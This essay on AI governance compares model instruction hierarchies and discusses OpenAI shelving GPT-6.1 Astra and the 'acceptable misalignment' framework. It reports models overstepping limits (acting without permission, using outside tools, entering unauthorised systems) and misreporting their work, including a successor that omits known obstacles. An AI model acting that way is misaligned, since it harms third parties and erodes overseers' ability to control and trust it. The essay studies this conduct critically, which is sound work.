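The frameworks determine whether a company may release a model, but they give the model no instructions for everyday conflicts. Anthropic gives those instructions in its "constitution", a document describing the character and priorities it wants its Claude models to have, and OpenAI gives them in its Model Spec. Anthropic uses "operator" for the business that deploys the model, which is closer to a fleet operator than to a safety driver. OpenAI calls the same business the "developer".

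In OpenAI's Model Spec, root-level instructions come only from the document itself and outrank all others. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, then the deploying business's, then the user's. Guidelines come last and are weak defaults that context can override. Anthropic's constitution generally gives businesses more trust than users, but treats the order less strictly. A business can restrict what Claude does, but cannot turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it is serving.

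Suppose a travel company tells an agent to recommend the company's own hotels, and a user asks for the cheapest room in town. The agent may promote those hotels, because the business has authority over its own product, but it should not lie to the user about which room is cheapest. As in the rulebooks for cars, the order of priority settles many conflicts in advance, but someone still has to decide how misleading a recommendation must be before it counts as a lie.

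People outside the conversation have no place in the ranking. If the agent overloads a small hotel's website with requests, the hotel's owner cannot order it to stop, and both documents treat text on a web page as information to weigh rather than as an instruction. General rules about avoiding harm are the owner's only protection, which leaves the owner in much the same position as a pedestrian near a robotaxi.

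OpenAI changed one such rule when it updated the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions moved from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an Anthropic model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The other rules against harm still apply, but a user who overrides this one may be accepting side effects that fall on somebody else, as when a passenger chooses how closely the car passes a cyclist.

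The update also reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, supporting human agency, and care. thezvi points out that these often conflict, and criticises many of the new examples because their right answers are obvious. A model or reader learns little from them about difficult cases.

The specification also controls behaviour less directly than it does in a car. A car's planner uses a specified following distance directly, while a language model learns from training that its developer bases partly on the document, and it may learn imperfectly. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The company also wants models to understand what people intend instead of following instructions literally. That could narrow the semantic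 gap in ordinary use, but it gives the model more room to guess wrongly about what it is allowed to do.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Over the summer, AI systems from several developers had behaved unpredictably or accessed outside systems during tests.

The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal interview, it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in telling users what it had and had not done, and worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

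Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping the model within its limits and preventing it from becoming "lazy", that is, giving up or doing poor work when it met an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The improvement and the failures may have had the same cause, because an agent that works around a missing password will finish more jobs and also enter more systems it is not authorised to use.

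Jain did not state the bar as a number. It seems to have involved a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, and it concerned how the model behaved, whereas the levels in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do. An agent that misreports its work or uses a tool without permission will usually cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore held the model back under a standard that does not follow from its published definition of severe harm.

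News reports of the decision do not name the person who made it. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse their decision. All of these people are part of OpenAI. Customers who might have accepted the model's faults in exchange for its persistence had no say, nor did the owners of systems it might have entered.

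Regulators did not have to act, and probably none of them could have blocked the launch beforehand. California could have sought penalties if OpenAI had broken its own published framework, but the state does not license models. In Europe, the AI Act allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model and require safeguards if it has serious concerns about systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. These powers became enforceable in August 2026, but they mainly apply to models on the market. The Commission would also have had to show that a tendency to exceed instructions amounted to a systemic risk.

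OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argued that any developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, though OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. If such a document for Astra were public, outsiders could see how far the model had fallen short.

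Shelving a release also leaves some exposure, because the developer can still use the model on its own computers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for research, internal use and public release, with isolated test environments for research and close monitoring for internal use. Anthropic's policy likewise covers internal models if they pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those Anthropic has already analysed. The equivalent for cars is a test fleet, like Uber's in Tempe.

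OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to the system card passage that thezvi quotes, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those with agents, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This weakness is similar to one of the two complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra, that it reported its work inaccurately.

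The omissions may have been less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's, OpenAI may have let improvements elsewhere in the model make up for them, or it may have tolerated more risk the second time. The public cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI has not published a fixed bar for comparing the two models. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and reads similar scores as a sign of falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve.

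OpenAI faced commercial pressure both times. The September announcement came a day before its annual conference for software developers, whose business it competes for with Anthropic. Bloomberg reports that the November release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The first decision shows that a company in a close race can still hold back a product, which weakens the claim that competition leaves it no choice. But the delay lasted less than two months, and a company seeking investors also has a selfish reason to avoid a scandal.

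### Acceptable misalignment and who judges it

OpenAI had to decide how much misbehaviour to accept because it could not train all of it out of the model. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier and colleagues argue that the same will always be true of robots that keep learning. They point out that, besides the problem of who chooses the values, values can conflict and change over time, and engineers may fail to teach them in full. Aligning a machine more closely with human values is therefore not enough, because it might still learn something unacceptable.

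They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so the designers use soft ground and avoid great heights. But designers who know that most falls are harmless still have to ask how often children fall, who gets hurt and whether further precautions would be reasonable. The three conditions for accepting residual risk develop this idea:

- The risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. Besides likelihood and severity, the assessment covers how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible, and whether small harms could add up.
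- It is justified if there are public reasons for tolerating it, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress.
- The judgement is open to revision if people can change it when new risks appear, as when hotter summers make playground equipment burn children.

GPT-6.1 Astra does badly on the first condition because an agent with outside tools can affect people its developer cannot identify, and some of its actions, such as sending private data to a stranger, cannot be undone. It does better on revision because OpenAI runs its models on computers it controls and can withdraw one from every customer at once. A developer could not do this with a model it had published for anyone to download.

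Justification is the hardest condition to test, because someone has to decide whether the reasons are good enough. Van Lier and colleagues divide the work into four stages. Developers first make the robot robust and disclose what they do not know about it. A group of specialists, practitioners, regulators, ethicists and other stakeholders then decides whether the risk of a particular use is acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable only after further reduction. Next, an organisation such as a hospital or museum introduces the robot gradually and works out with the people there which learned behaviour to permit. Individuals may use it at home only after these three stages.

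This gives the developer less power than the AI companies' frameworks do, because other people judge its reasons before the machine enters service. But the proposal does not say who appoints the group, what happens if its members disagree, or whether a developer must obey the group. It also leaves the question of who will oversee the stages to future work. If the developer chose the group, it might contain nobody who would bear the risk, while a regulator's choice of members would bring in the regulator's own tolerance for risk.

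Van Lier and colleagues rightly refuse to treat people's willingness to use a technology as proof that its risks are ethically acceptable. People may lack information or alternatives, and an agent's popularity with its users does not show that the people whose data it exposes accept the risk. Anthropic meets part of the condition by publishing how it weighs risks and benefits, so outsiders can read its reasons. But the executives who wrote or approved those reasons also decide whether they are sufficient, and external reviewers can only object. The test would be stronger if a reviewer had the power to refuse and the company could not replace that reviewer.

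It is also uncertain whether the stages would work for software agents. The proposal relies on people being able to anticipate roughly what a machine can do, as they can with a dog, whose body limits its actions. An agent's limits depend on its permissions, which someone can change with one setting. A panel could assess a museum robot, but a general-purpose agent may have thousands of uses, some of which its customers have not thought of yet. Van Lier and colleagues leave open how their method would apply to systems based on language models.

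A developer could still introduce an agent gradually. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, but planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days, which is too soon for an organisation to learn which behaviour to permit. Waiting months between stages would produce better evidence but also give competitors time to catch up, so the company and its critics would probably disagree about how long to wait.
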